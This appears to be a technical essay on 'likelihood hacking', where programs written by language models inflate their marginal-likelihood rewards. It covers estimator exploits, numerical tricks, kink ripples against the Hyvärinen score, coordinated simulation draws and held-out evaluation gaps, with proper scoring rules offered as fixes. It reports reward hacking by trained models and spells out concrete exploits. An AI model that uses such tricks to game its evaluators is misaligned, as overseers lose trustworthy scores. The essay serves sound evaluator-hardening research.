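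Lotfi and colleagues derive a similar penalty for guarantees about performance on new data, where comparing k models adds log k to the complexity term. Log k grows slowly, but tuning a continuous setting amounts to comparing infinitely many models, which leaves no guarantee. They criticise earlier advice to keep widening the search until it finds models with a better marginal likelihood, because this could easily lead to overfitting.

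If the program writer sees the data first, k is the number of programs it could have written across all possible data, not just the number it did write. For a hundred flips there are 2¹⁰⁰ memorising programs, one for each possible sequence. The natural log of that number is 69.3, exactly the amount by which memorising beats a fair coin.

With three flips, each of the eight memorising programs is normalised, but the procedure that chooses among them is not. Whichever sequence occurs, one of the programs scores 0. If we treat the search and its winning program as a single system, that system gives Z = 1 to each of the eight sequences, so its total mass is 8, the same as the copying program's.

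The remedy is a prior over programs. Before seeing the data, we divide a total probability of 1 among all the programs the search could return, and we then add the log of the winner's share to its score. If each of the eight memorising programs gets a share of 1/8, the winner scores 0 − 2.08 = −2.08, the same as a fair coin. With this prior, the limit on beating the truth by luck holds for the whole search, however many programs it tries.

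Code length is one way to set the shares. If each extra bit of code halves a program's share, it lowers the score by 0.69 nats. Storing a hundred arbitrary flips takes about a hundred bits, so the penalty cancels the gain from memorising them. With real code, the length has to reflect the model and not its formatting, because otherwise a long variable name or a comment would also lower the score. Karwowski and colleagues mention a related 2019 approach by Saad and colleagues, which used a grammar for a restricted modelling language to assign probabilities to programs.

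A language model can also supply the prior, since it already gives every program a probability. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reward is log Z and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best possible model writes each program with probability proportional to its original probability times Z, which is Bayes' rule applied to programs. Karwowski and colleagues trained without this penalty, so their reward favoured the highest-scoring program however unlikely it had been at the start. The penalty would work as a true prior only if the original model hadn't seen the data in its prompt, because otherwise it could assign a high probability to a memorising program from the beginning.

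A prior over programs doesn't prevent a model from raising its score by exploiting rounded data. A loop that puts a narrow spike on every tenth of a degree takes only a few lines of code, so the prior can give it fairly high probability, and it keeps its advantage on new readings. To remove that gain, the evaluator must score the probability of an interval instead of the density at a point.

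## Can a program exploit the algorithm that estimates its likelihood?

A program can in principle exploit the algorithm, because the reward is usually an estimate of Z, and anything that raises the estimate raises the reward. This is a separate problem from likelihood hacking, which is defined by the exact Z. Even a normalised program can score too high if the evaluator overestimates Z.

Nobody has yet shown a trained language model exploiting an estimator in this setting. A simple calculation also shows that there is a limit to how much a valid program could gain by exploiting the sampler that Karwowski and colleagues used in the coin-flip runs, but some other estimators are much easier to exploit.

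### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest method, averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior, works badly when few draws land near values that explain the data. Suppose a program models one measurement, 0, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and gives the unknown mean a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100,000. The exact log Z is −12.4. A draw contributes noticeably only if it falls within about 3 units of 0, and only about 1.2% of runs with 500 draws include such a draw. In the other runs, the estimate is usually thousands of nats too low.

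Sequential Monte Carlo approaches the data gradually. PyMC's version multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power β, which rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of particles from the prior, with β = 0.
2. Increase β, and weight each particle by its likelihood raised to the size of the increase. By default, PyMC chooses the increase that leaves the weighted particles worth about half as many equally weighted ones.
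3. Multiply the running estimate of Z by the average weight.
4. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights, which copies the good ones and drops the bad ones.
5. Move each particle by a few random steps, so that the copies spread out, and return to step 2 until β reaches 1.

The code of PyMC (2024) updates the log marginal likelihood from the weights at every stage. With N particles θᵢ and likelihood L, the final estimate is

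Ẑ = ∏ₜ (1/N) Σᵢ L(θᵢ)^(βₜ − βₜ₋₁)

where the particles change from stage to stage. For the unknown-bias coin program and the flips heads, heads, tails, the 500 particles from the prior are already worth about 365 equally weighted ones. One stage is therefore enough, and the method reduces to the simple average. Its standard error is about 0.03 nats.

The formula also puts an upper bound on Ẑ. The average weight at each stage can't exceed the largest weight, so Ẑ can't exceed the highest likelihood that any particle reached. For heads, heads, tails, that likelihood is at most 4/27, so the unknown-bias program can't score above −1.91 in any run. More generally, if a program only multiplies probabilities of coin flips, its estimated log Z can't be positive.

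Sampling luck alone therefore can't explain the positive rewards in the coin-flip runs. Something else in those programs, such as a free score term, must have pushed a particle's weight above 1. This doesn't prove likelihood hacking in every case. A program could draw p from a flat prior and use a free score term to add the log of a narrow Beta density. Its total mass would be 1, but some weights could exceed 1, so in principle an unlucky set of particles could give a positive estimate. Some of the 22 programs that the numerical audit left unresolved could be like this.

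### Rare large overestimates

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, explain how errors behave when an estimator is unbiased, meaning that Ẑ equals Z on average over many runs. Simple prior sampling is unbiased, and so is sequential Monte Carlo if its stages are fixed in advance. (PyMC chooses its stages by looking at the particles, so for its estimates the following results hold only approximately.)

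Because Ẑ is never negative, it can't be far too high very often without raising the average. The chance of overestimating by more than b nats satisfies

P(log Ẑ > log Z + b) < e⁻ᵇ

The estimate log Ẑ therefore exceeds log Z by more than 5 nats in fewer than 0.7% of runs. Underestimates have no such limit, and the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z.

The wide-prior example shows both effects. When one of the 500 draws lands near 0, the simple estimate can be up to 200 times too high, or 5.3 nats. These rare overestimates exactly balance the many runs with estimates near zero. But even the luckiest run usually scores about −7.1, well below the −1.27 of a program with a sensible prior.

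A model trained on the average of log Ẑ would thus tend to lose reward by writing programs that are hard to integrate. This protects against one kind of cheating but also distorts the reward, because when two programs are equally good, the one that the sampler handles more easily gets the higher average score.

### Picking the luckiest program

Choosing the top score from a long list has the opposite effect. If 800 programs are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean of the list. For the coin program, that is 0.09 nats, too little to matter.

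With a standard error of 3 nats, the top estimate would be 9.5 nats above the mean. If the estimator of Z is unbiased, normal errors of this size in log Z must be centred 4.5 nats below the true value, so the top estimate would be about 5.0 nats too high. A program with the same log Z and a precise estimate would score higher than most of the noisy programs but lower than the luckiest. GRPO compares rewards with the group average, so it would tend to discourage the noisy programs, while a search that keeps only the best score would favour them. Replaying rare successes during training would partly restore the selection for noisy programs.

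If a program is normalised and was written before anyone saw the data, the earlier limit on outscoring the true distribution by luck still holds when an unbiased estimate replaces Z. The same argument works when we average over sampler runs as well as datasets.

The size of the errors depends heavily on the model. Grosse and colleagues tested estimators on three kinds of model, each with 50 simulated data points in 25 dimensions. They compared sequential Monte Carlo with annealed importance sampling, which also increases the exponent on the likelihood in stages but doesn't resample. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in nats) and the computing time.

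| Model | Sequential Monte Carlo | Annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 4.6 in 9.7 seconds | 7.0 in 37.8 seconds |
| Low-rank matrix | Never below 10 | 8.6 in 1.6 seconds |
| Binary attributes | 11.9 in 20.5 minutes, 4.7 in 69 minutes | 7.5 in 16.5 minutes |

Their sequential method used a single particle and added one data point at a time, so these figures don't measure PyMC's accuracy. In the same experiments, fitting the wrong kind of model lowered the score by between 5.7 and 69.1 nats, so an error of 10 nats could be enough to rank the wrong model first. The figures do show that removing a few nats of error can take a long time. At 20 minutes each, scoring 800 programs one after another would take 11 days.

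### Estimators that score high when they fail

The harmonic mean estimator is popular because it needs only samples from the posterior, which an analyst often has already. The average of 1/L over the posterior equals 1/Z, so the estimator averages 1/L over the samples and inverts the result. However, most of the posterior average can come from values of the unknowns that fit the data very badly, where 1/L is enormous, and the sampler almost never draws those values.

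In the wide-prior example, 500 posterior samples typically give a log Z of about −1.8, although the exact value is −12.4. With a prior standard deviation of 1,000, the exact value is −7.8, but the estimate is still about −1.8. The estimate hardly changes with the width of the prior, so a program could use extremely vague priors without the usual penalty. According to astro-informatics' *Harmonic mean estimator*, the method "can fail catastrophically". Grosse and colleagues found that it vastly overestimated Z on their clustering model, and running it longer barely helped.

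Chib's method can turn a failed run into a high score even more directly. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

Z = (prior × likelihood at a chosen point) / (posterior density at that point)

and estimates the denominator from posterior samples. If the sampler never reaches the peak that contains the chosen point, the estimated density there is close to zero and the quotient becomes enormous. Models with interchangeable parts have many such peaks. For example, relabelling the groups in a mixture of five groups gives 120 equivalent peaks. A program writer rewarded through this method could gain by adding groups that make the sampler get stuck.

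Nested sampling, another common method, was among the more accurate methods tested. Its likelihood estimates tended to be too low on average, but on the clustering model many individual runs gave estimates that were significantly too high. A search that keeps the single run with the highest estimate would select one of these.

### Faults in the arithmetic

A program can also define a correctly normalised density but compute it wrongly because of a computer's limited precision. For example, a standard normal distribution restricted to values above 9 has a maximum density of about 9.1, which is a log density of 2.2 nats. Its density is the ordinary normal density divided by the probability of a value above 9. If the program computes that probability as 1 minus the probability of a value below 9, double-precision arithmetic rounds the result to zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite density.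 An evaluator that caps rewards without checking for infinities would then give the program the maximum reward.

Karwowski and colleagues say that their type checks can't prevent failures such as numerical overflow. Their formal language uses exact real numbers, so its guarantee doesn't cover rounding.

A program can also exploit quadrature, which replaces the integral with a sum over fixed points. In their Stan experiment, Karwowski and colleagues evaluated each program at equally spaced slopes within a bounded range. Suppose the points are 0.1 apart and a program gives the slope a normal prior centred on one of them, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The prior density there is 399. Multiplying it by the spacing gives the prior a total probability of 39.9 instead of 1, so a reward of log Z would be 3.69 nats too high even though the program is normalised.

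The reward in that experiment happened to block this trick, because subtracting log Z for the training data cancels the factor of 39.9. The result is still a valid predictive score if the program's distribution for new data is normalised and the points stay fixed. The program that earned 1841.57 was a likelihood hack, because its distribution for new data was not normalised.

The same team's audit also used quadrature to integrate the predictive density over possible measurements. Quadrature is unreliable if the density doesn't fall off at large values, because a finite set of points can give a finite total even when the true integral is infinite. The team's checks flagged such programs, which they say were very rare. Dropping constants, as Stan does, can also inflate the score of a valid model, but this is simpler to fix because the evaluator only has to switch it off.

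### How much the training runs can tell us

The language model that judged coin-flip programs never labelled one as gaming the evaluator, but this is weak evidence about whether programs can exploit the estimator. The judge assessed code, which would not show a lucky run of the sampler. The integral is also easy to estimate with three coin flips, so the programs had little estimation error to exploit.

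We therefore can't tell from the experiments what would happen with models whose integrals are hard to compute. Karwowski and colleagues expect that languages with intractable likelihoods would allow new attacks on the inference algorithm.

### Better estimates and bounds

Rescoring the best programs with fresh random seeds takes little compute and removes most of the benefit of luck. A program that won because of one lucky draw will usually drop in the ranking, provided the evaluator uses the new score, not the higher of the two. Fresh seeds don't correct errors that recur in every run, such as the harmonic mean's bias or a division by zero. Averaging more runs also has limits. Grosse and colleagues combined 25 runs of each method, which made little difference to the inaccurate ones.

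Bidirectional Monte Carlo checks an estimate of the log marginal likelihood, log Z, using two runs. The forward run starts from the prior and tends to underestimate log Z. The reverse run starts from an exact posterior sample and gradually removes the data's influence. It gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so it tends to overestimate log Z. If the two estimates agree within a nat, the true value is very unlikely to be more than a few nats away.

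An exact posterior sample is available only for simulated data. If a program draws its unknowns and then draws data from them, those unknowns are an exact posterior sample for those data. Grosse and colleagues knew of no accurate upper bound for real data, so the method can test how well the engine handles a model but can't certify the reward itself. The method also assumes that the program simulates from the same model that it scores, and a PyMC program with a free score term violates that assumption.

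Guaranteed bounds avoid sampling. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, divide the range of each random draw into intervals and follow every interval through the program. For each one, they compute the lowest and highest possible weight. Multiplying these weights by the interval's probability and summing over all intervals gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on Z.

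We can calculate these bounds by hand for the coin. With heads, heads, tails and p between a and b, the likelihood lies between a²(1 − b) and b²(1 − a). If we divide the range of p into ten equal intervals, Z lies between 0.054 and 0.121. With a hundred intervals, it lies between 0.0800 and 0.0867. The exact value is 0.0833. For a program with three unknowns, a hundred intervals for each means a million combinations. Beutner and colleagues say that their tool, GuBPI, generally struggles with high-dimensional models. They recommend it mainly for testing inference software, and in one example they used its bounds to prove that a sampler in Pyro had returned a wrong posterior.

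Where such bounds can be computed in reasonable time, the evaluator could use the lower bound as the reward, so that estimation error could only reduce a program's reward. This would not stop likelihood hacking, because a program that adds 5 to its score also raises its lower bound by a corresponding amount.

Some restricted languages compute marginal likelihoods exactly, which leaves no estimate to exploit. In *Toward Probabilistic Coarse-to-Fine Program Synthesis*, Bowers, Lew and colleagues (2024) suggest two of these, Dice and SPPL, as good target languages for program synthesis. But neither can express the recursive list-processing programs they wanted to generate. They also expected that general-purpose unbiased estimators accurate enough to be useful would be too slow for the inner loop of a search.

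Their prototype instead computes likelihoods with rules designed for its small language. It starts with a vague random program and replaces the random parts step by step, using the likelihood to rank the possible replacements. In one five-step example, it ranked the right replacement first in four steps and 34th of 1,898 in the other. This is only one toy example, but it suggests that a search doesn't need noisy estimates if its language is narrow enough.

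## Would a different scoring rule remove the incentive?

Several scoring rules remove the reward for adding a constant to the score. Unlike log Z, each one requires scores for datasets that never occurred, derivatives of the program's density, or simulated data. Some of these requirements give a program writer new ways to cheat.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule gives a forecast q a reward S(q, y) when the outcome is y. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the data come from p can't expect a higher reward by reporting something else:

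E_p[S(p, y)] ≥ E_p[S(q, y)] for every distribution q

Here E_p means the average over data drawn from p. The rule is strictly proper if p is the only report that reaches the maximum.

Rules that look reasonable can fail this test. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. An honest forecaster earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but one who claims heads is certain earns 0.6. Gneiting and Raftery give another example, a criterion for choosing models that adds the squared error of the prediction to the predicted variance. A forecaster does best on it by claiming no uncertainty.

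Propriety concerns expected reward on data the forecaster hasn't seen, so a program that hard-codes the observed flips can still earn a top score under a strictly proper rule. The definition also compares only probability distributions, and a program with M ≠ 1 doesn't define one.

### Why the log score needs M = 1

The proof that the log score is proper shows exactly where it depends on normalisation. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over data drawn from p gives

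E_p[log q(y)] − E_p[log p(y)] ≤ ∫ q(y) dy − 1 = M − 1

If q is normalised, the right side is 0, so no q can beat the true distribution p. The shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is zero only when q matches p:

E_p[log q(y)] = E_p[log p(y)] − KL(p‖q)

For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, an honest report of 0.6 scores −0.67 nats on average and a report of 0.9 scores −0.98, so the divergence is 0.31 nats.

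Multiplying a program's density by c leaves the divergence unchanged but raises the expected reward by log c, which has no upper limit. The log score is strictly proper for normalised programs, but no program maximises its expected value if total mass is unrestricted.

Replacing the logarithm with another function of q(y) doesn't help. Gneiting and Raftery review Bernardo's 1979 theorem that, under regularity conditions, the only proper rules that use nothing but the density at the observed value are the log score, its multiples, and versions that add a term depending only on the data. Any other proper rule has to use more information about the program.

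### Charging for excess mass

The most direct repair is to compute M and subtract its logarithm:

log Z(y) − log M

If the program multiplies its density by c, both terms rise by log c and the reward doesn't change. This reward equals the corrected model's score from the earlier decomposition. A program with infinite M gets no valid score.

Another repair follows from the proof above, by moving M − 1 to the left side of the inequality:

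log Z(y) − M + 1

No program, whatever its total mass, can beat the true distribution on this score. If a normalised program multiplies its density by c, the reward changes by log c − c + 1. The derivative of this change is 1/c − 1, so the change peaks at zero when c = 1 and is negative for every other c. Adding 5 to the running total raises log Z by 5 but raises M from 1 to 148.4, so the reward falls by 142.4.

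*The Poisson transform for unnormalised statistical models* (Barthelmé and Chopin, 2014) uses nearly the same formula to fit models whose normalising constant is too hard to compute. It treats the data as points from a Poisson process, which scatters a random number of points with a given intensity at each location. If the intensity is Z, the log-likelihood of seeing exactly one point, at y, is log Z(y) − M, where M is the expected number of points. For a program with M = 148.4, the expected number of datasets is in effect about 148, but only one occurred.

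Barthelmé and Chopin prove that if a modeller adds a free constant to the log density and maximises this score, the best constant is minus the log of the total mass. A program writer rewarded with this score would therefore gain by normalising its model with `target +=`, which it could otherwise use to inflate its score.

### The quadratic score

The quadratic score has no logarithm:

2q(y) − ∫ q(y′)² dy′

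For discrete data, the integral is a sum. Gneiting and Raftery note that, apart from a constant, this is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950. Its expected value is

∫ p² − ∫ (p − q)²

The expected score is highest when q equals p everywhere, even if q can have any total mass. If a program multiplies the true density p by c, its expected score is (2c − c²)∫p², which peaks at c = 1.

For a program with the wrong shape, however, the best c can differ from 1. Suppose a fair coin is flipped once and a program gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1. Its expected quadratic score is 0.18. Multiplying both numbers by 0.61 raises the score to 0.30, though a program that gives each side 0.5 would score 0.50. Because the quadratic score rewards some bad models for reporting too little mass, the evaluator should divide by M before applying the quadratic score. With log Z − M + 1, the best total mass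 is always 1, however bad the model.

The table applies these rules to programs from the earlier coin example, averaged over flips generated with a uniformly random bias.

| Program | log Z | log Z − log M | log Z − M + 1 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias (the truth) | −1.94 | −1.94 | −1.94 | 0.17 |
| Same, plus a constant of 1 | −0.94 | −1.94 | −2.65 | −0.33 |
| Same, plus a constant of 5 | 3.06 | −1.94 | −144.35 | −3,622 |
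| Each flip's probability added to itself | 0.14 | −1.94 | −6.86 | −8.00 |
| Flips observed twice | −3.30 | −2.23 | −2.64 | 0.11 |
| p set to the observed flip | 0 | −2.08 | −7.00 | −6.00 |

Four of the five faulty programs score higher than the true model under log Z. None of them do under the other rules, although some tie with it when log M is subtracted.

### Paying for the integral

Correcting every reward in a coin-flip training step would take 6,400 estimates of Z instead of 800, because each program has to run on all eight sequences. Karwowski and colleagues did not correct the reward this way.

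For a hundred flips, the evaluator can't run every sequence, but it could estimate M from random ones. Barthelmé and Chopin point out that Monte Carlo can estimate the integrals in their method without bias. An unbiased estimate can still be too low in nearly every run. For the unknown-bias program, each possible number of heads from 0 to 100 has 1/101 of the total mass. A thousand random sequences will mostly contain between about 34 and 66 heads, so the estimate typically includes only about a third of the mass. Subtracting the log of that estimate raises the program's score by an undeserved 1.1 nats. A fair-coin program gets no such bonus, because all its sequences have the same probability.

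A much cheaper method is to normalise one flip at a time. The evaluator gives the program the first t − 1 flips, then runs it once with heads added and once with tails added. The corrected probability of the actual flip is

Z(y₁, …, yₜ) / [Z(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, heads) + Z(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, tails)]

The corrected probabilities of a flip's two possible values always sum to 1. This holds even when the estimates of Z are noisy, provided the evaluator uses the same estimates in the numerator and denominator. Multiplying the corrected probabilities for all the flips therefore gives a valid probability for the whole sequence, whatever code the program contains. A sequence of 100 flips takes 200 runs, two per flip. Applying the same remedy exposed the false gains in Parameter Golf.

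For measurements, each sum becomes an integral over one number. If the evaluator always approximates the integral at the same points, a program can make its density tiny at those points and large everywhere else. The computed mass is then close to zero, which makes the corrected score very large. Choosing the points at random for every evaluation makes this harder, although narrow spikes in the density can still fall between the points.

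### Scoring slopes with the Hyvärinen score

Another approach avoids the integral by using only derivatives of the log density to compute the score. Adding a constant to the log density raises the whole curve but leaves its slope and curvature unchanged, so it can't improve the score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) recommends such homogeneous rules when the normalising constant is too hard to compute or doesn't exist.

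The simplest is the Hyvärinen score, which Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, use to compare models. Papers differ on whether a good forecast should get a high or a low score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) explains, and Dawid and Musio define theirs as a penalty. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the score for one measurement is

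H(y, q) = −2(log q)″ − [(log q)′]²

where the primes are derivatives with respect to y. To see why this is proper, average the first term over data drawn from p and integrate by parts:

−2∫ p (log q)″ dy = 2∫ p′ (log q)′ dy = 2E_p[(log p)′(log q)′]

This step assumes that the curves are smooth and that p(log q)′ vanishes at the ends of the range. Completing the square then gives

E_p[H(y, q)] = E_p[((log p)′)²] − E_p[((log p)′ − (log q)′)²]

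The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when log q and log p have the same slope everywhere on the line. In that case q and p are identical apart from a constant factor.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is [2σ² − (y − μ)²]/σ⁴. It stays the same if a program adds 5 to its running total, doubles every density or drops the usual constants. A bonus such as 5x that depends on a predictor also has no effect, because the score uses only derivatives with respect to y.

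The exploit with the highest score in the Stan experiment added squared residuals instead of subtracting them. With r = y − βx, its log density for one point is r² plus a constant, so its slope is 2r and its curvature is 2. The Hyvärinen score is then

−2 × 2 − (2r)² = −4 − 4r²

An honest model with the true slope and the experiment's noise (σ = 2.3) scores +0.19 on average, while the exploit with the same slope averages −25.2. Averaging over β can't raise the exploit's score above −4. Dawid and Musio show that the averaged model's score is the posterior mean of the scores at each value of the unknowns, minus a variance, and the exploit scores −4 or less at every value of β.

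### Exploiting kinks

Integration by parts fails if the log density has kinks, which are points where its slope jumps. A program can use them to raise its Hyvärinen score without limit.

Take any honest density and divide the line into cells 0.001 wide. In each cell, add

−500d²

to the log density, where d is the distance from y to the centre of the cell. This adds a row of tiny downward parabolas that meet in kinks at the cell edges. Since d is at most 0.0005, the added term never falls below −0.000125, so it changes the density by at most about 0.01%. Nobody would notice the difference on a graph, and the total mass stays well within the 0.05-nat tolerance of Karwowski and colleagues' audit.

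The curvature of each parabola is −1,000, which adds 2,000 to the score. The slope never exceeds 0.5 in size, so on its own it subtracts at most 0.25. The score for each data point is therefore inflated by about 2,000, while the average score without the hack is 0.19. Making the cells ten times narrower and the curvature ten times stronger raises the bonus to 20,000 and makes the ripple ten times smaller.

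At each kink, the slope jumps from −0.5 to +0.5. With 1,000 kinks per unit of length, these jumps add up to an upward bend of 1,000, which exactly cancels the parabolas' downward bend. But a measurement almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the score includes only the downward bend. A program can build the ripple in a line or two with a remainder function.

Requiring smooth densities doesn't fully close this loophole. A program could make its curve smooth by rounding off each kink over a width of one billionth. The score is then proper again, but only because about one measurement in a million lands on a rounded corner and incurs a loss of about two billion. With eight test points per program, about one program in 125,000 would be caught. Capping the largest possible loss would nearly eliminate even that risk.

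Kinks can also lower the scores of honest programs. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, and its log density falls in a straight line on either side. With a scale of 1, its derivatives give a score of −1 at every measurement, although integration by parts would give an average of +1. A normal distribution with the same variance averages +0.5, so it beats the Laplace model even on Laplace data. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (Grazian, Masiani and Robert, 2015) therefore lists Laplace models among those to which the method may not apply.

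### Results from Bayesian model comparison

Dawid and Musio chose the Hyvärinen score for comparing models with improper priors because the arbitrary constants in those priors don't affect it. It also limits the penalty for a vague prior. In the earlier example of one measurement at 0, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 1,000 lowers the Hyvärinen score from 1 to almost 0. Widening the prior further can't take that score below 0, whereas the log score keeps falling without limit.

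*Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute the score by sequential Monte Carlo. The same runs can supply both log Z and the Hyvärinen score, so the two take similar amounts of computation, but the Hyvärinen estimate tends to be noisier for a given number of particles. The evaluator should also score each observation given the earlier ones, because scoring the whole dataset at once doesn't reliably find the right model, even with unlimited data. The drawback is that with small datasets, the result depends on the order of the observations.

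In one test, Shao and colleagues generated 1,000 measurements and compared a model with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 against a model with a mean of 0 and an unknown variance. When only one model was correct, the Hyvärinen score and the marginal likelihood both selected it. When the data had a mean of 4 and a variance of 3, which neither model could represent, the marginal likelihood selected the model with the unknown mean, while the Hyvärinen score selected the model with the unknown variance, which could grow to 19.

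The choice of rule therefore affects which wrong model scores best. The next table gives the expected loss when the data follow a standard normal distribution but the program reports half or double the true standard deviation. The rules use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last row is the continuous ranked probability score, which works from simulated data.

| Rule | Loss with half the true spread | Loss with double the true spread |
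|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Quadratic | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Hyvärinen | 9.00 | 0.56 |
| Continuous ranked probability | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The Hyvärinen score penalizes overconfidence 16 times as heavily as underconfidence, which is why the wide model scores better. An automated modeller trained on it would probably learn to overstate uncertainty whenever it couldn't find the right structure.

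In simulations by Grazian and colleagues, the method did very well on normal linear models, though its evidence for the right model grew about four times more slowly than the marginal likelihood's. When the data came from a Pareto distribution and the alternative was a normal one, it often chose the wrong model, while the marginal likelihood was always right. The Pareto density starts abruptly at a minimum value, which breaks the condition on the ends of the range and may explain the failure. Grazian and colleagues also object that transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms, changes the score.

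Coin flips have no derivatives, but homogeneous rules exist for discrete data too. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) discusses their use in model selection, and Shao and colleagues developed a version for counts. A simple rule for flips compares Z(y) with its value after reversing one flip:

log [Z(y) / (Z(y) + Z(y with flip i reversed))]

Summing this over a hundred flips takes 101 runs. Any constant factor cancels. The program that copies the observed flips scores log ½ per flip, the same as a fair coin.

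### Scores from simulated data

An evaluator can also ignore the program's density entirely and run the program forwards to generate data. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares these simulated values with the real one. Gneiting and Raftery give it in the form

CRPS = ½E|X − X′| − E|X − y|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the program and y is the observed value. The second term penalises draws that are far from y. The first compensates the program for spread, so that honest uncertainty pays. The energy score extends the same formula to several measurements at once by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between two vectors.

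Under the CRPS, a program that predicts a standard normal distribution scores −0.23 if the outcome is 0. The best possible score is 0, which a program gets by always drawing exactly the right value. A program can therefore gain only a limited amount by memorising an observation, whereas a narrow spike can raise the log score and the Hyvärinen score without limit. The spikes that exploited temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree gain only about 0.00004 degrees under the CRPS, even if infinitely narrow.

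A free score term can't add to this score directly, because PyMC ignores a Potential when it simulates from the prior. If the program first fits some training data, the Potential can change the posterior and hence the simulated values, but the evaluator still compares those values with real data, as it would any others. The score doesn't measure whether the density is correct, so a program can simulate and score well while its Potential distorts the posterior that a scientist later uses.

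The program that sets p to the observed flip simulates exactly that flip, so it would earn a perfect simulation score of 0 every time. Rerunning the program on other possible data exposes this trick, but a simulation score exposes it only if the evaluator withholds the outcome from the simulator.

The evaluator must also control the randomness. Suppose it uses two draws, and a program can coordinate them so that the first is always −1,000 and the second +1,000. For any outcome between those values, the first term is ½ × 2,000 = 1,000 and the average distance to the outcome is also 1,000, so this useless forecast scores a perfect 0. The evaluator can prevent this by running the program separately for each draw, with a fresh random seed and no shared memory. Alternatively, it can treat the two draws as the complete forecast and include each draw's zero distance from itself. The first term then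 falls to 500 and the program scores −500.

The CRPS also penalizes outcomes far from the prediction less heavily than the log score does. If a program predicts a standard normal distribution and the outcome is 10, the log score is −50.9 but the CRPS is −9.4. This makes training more stable, but it weakens the incentive to model rare events well.

| Rule | What the evaluator computes | Suitable data | New assumption |
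|---|---|---|---|
| log Z − log M, or log Z − M + 1 | Z for every possible dataset, or for every possible next value | Discrete data; measurements if the integral is manageable | The evaluator finds all the mass |
| Quadratic | The same, plus the sum or integral of Z² | The same | The same, and division by M first |
| Hyvärinen | Derivatives, averaged over the posterior | Unrounded measurements | No kinks or extremely sharp bends |
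| CRPS and energy score | Simulated datasets | Numerical data, including rounded values | The program can't see the outcome or coordinate its draws |

For coin flips and other data with few possible next values, normalising one value at a time is the strongest of these options, because it turns any program into a valid model and keeps the log score's sensitivity. For measurements, the CRPS is harder to exploit than the Hyvärinen score if the evaluator controls the simulation. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments don't show how a language model would respond to either, since the researchers trained only on log Z and on differences between values of log Z.

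## Do held-out data and predictive checks catch it?

Held-out data catches a program that has memorised the data it was written for, but not one that inflates its density, because the inflation applies to new data too. Predictive checks compare simulated data with real data. A constant bonus doesn't improve a program's results on these checks, but they can't detect it either. To detect it, the evaluator has to estimate the total mass M or have someone read the code.

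### Memorised data and inflated densities

Suppose a program writer sees the flips heads, heads, tails and submits four programs. The evaluator then runs each program on three new flips of a fair coin.

| Program | log Z, original flips | Average log Z, new flips |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias | −2.48 | −2.21 |
| Original flips memorised with probability 0.99 each | −0.03 | −6.92 |
| Unknown bias, plus a constant of 5 | +2.52 | +2.79 |
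| p set to the observed flip | 0 | 0 |

On the new flips, the memorising program's score drops far below the honest program's, as it should. But the constant still adds 5 nats, and the copying program still scores 0.

In Karwowski and colleagues' formal set-up, the program writer sees one sample and a trusted evaluator computes log Z on a separate, held-out sample. Their Stan experiment also graded programs on held-out points, but a program whose score rose as its line moved away from the data still received a reward of 1841.57.

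*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly edits a Stan program and sees the program's log score on held-out data after each edit. The program itself computes the numbers that are graded. It has to output a list called `log_lik`, with one log density for each test point, and it could set every entry to 100. Dürr argues that the agent can't game the score with overconfident or underconfident predictions, which is true if the program is normalised but doesn't rule out filling `log_lik` with arbitrary values.

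File permissions prevent the agent from reading the test data, but the Stan program receives the test responses as input, so it could also fit its model to them. Dürr reports no such behaviour. A safer evaluator would withhold the test responses from the program, have it return a standard distribution and its parameters, and compute the density itself.

### Ways of splitting the data

The simplest method is to fit the model to one part of the data and grade it on the rest. With a small test set, the grade is noisy. Even when a normal model has exactly the right parameters, the log score of one point has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, so an average over eight points has a standard error of 0.25 nats. Karwowski and colleagues chose eight test points because fewer made the reward too noisy and more made the numerical integration harder.

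Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from all the others and adds up the log densities. When the unknown-bias program is scored on the flips heads, heads, tails, each head has a probability of 1/2 given the other two flips, and the tail has a probability of 1/4. The total is log(1/16), or −2.77.

Leave-one-out cross-validation has a small built-in bias. If 50 of 100 flips are heads, leaving out a head leaves 49 heads and 50 tails, so the fitted model slightly favours tails. Leaving out a tail has the opposite effect, so the model always favours the wrong outcome. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this can lead modellers to choose too little regularisation, because strongly regularised models stay closest to the average of their training data.

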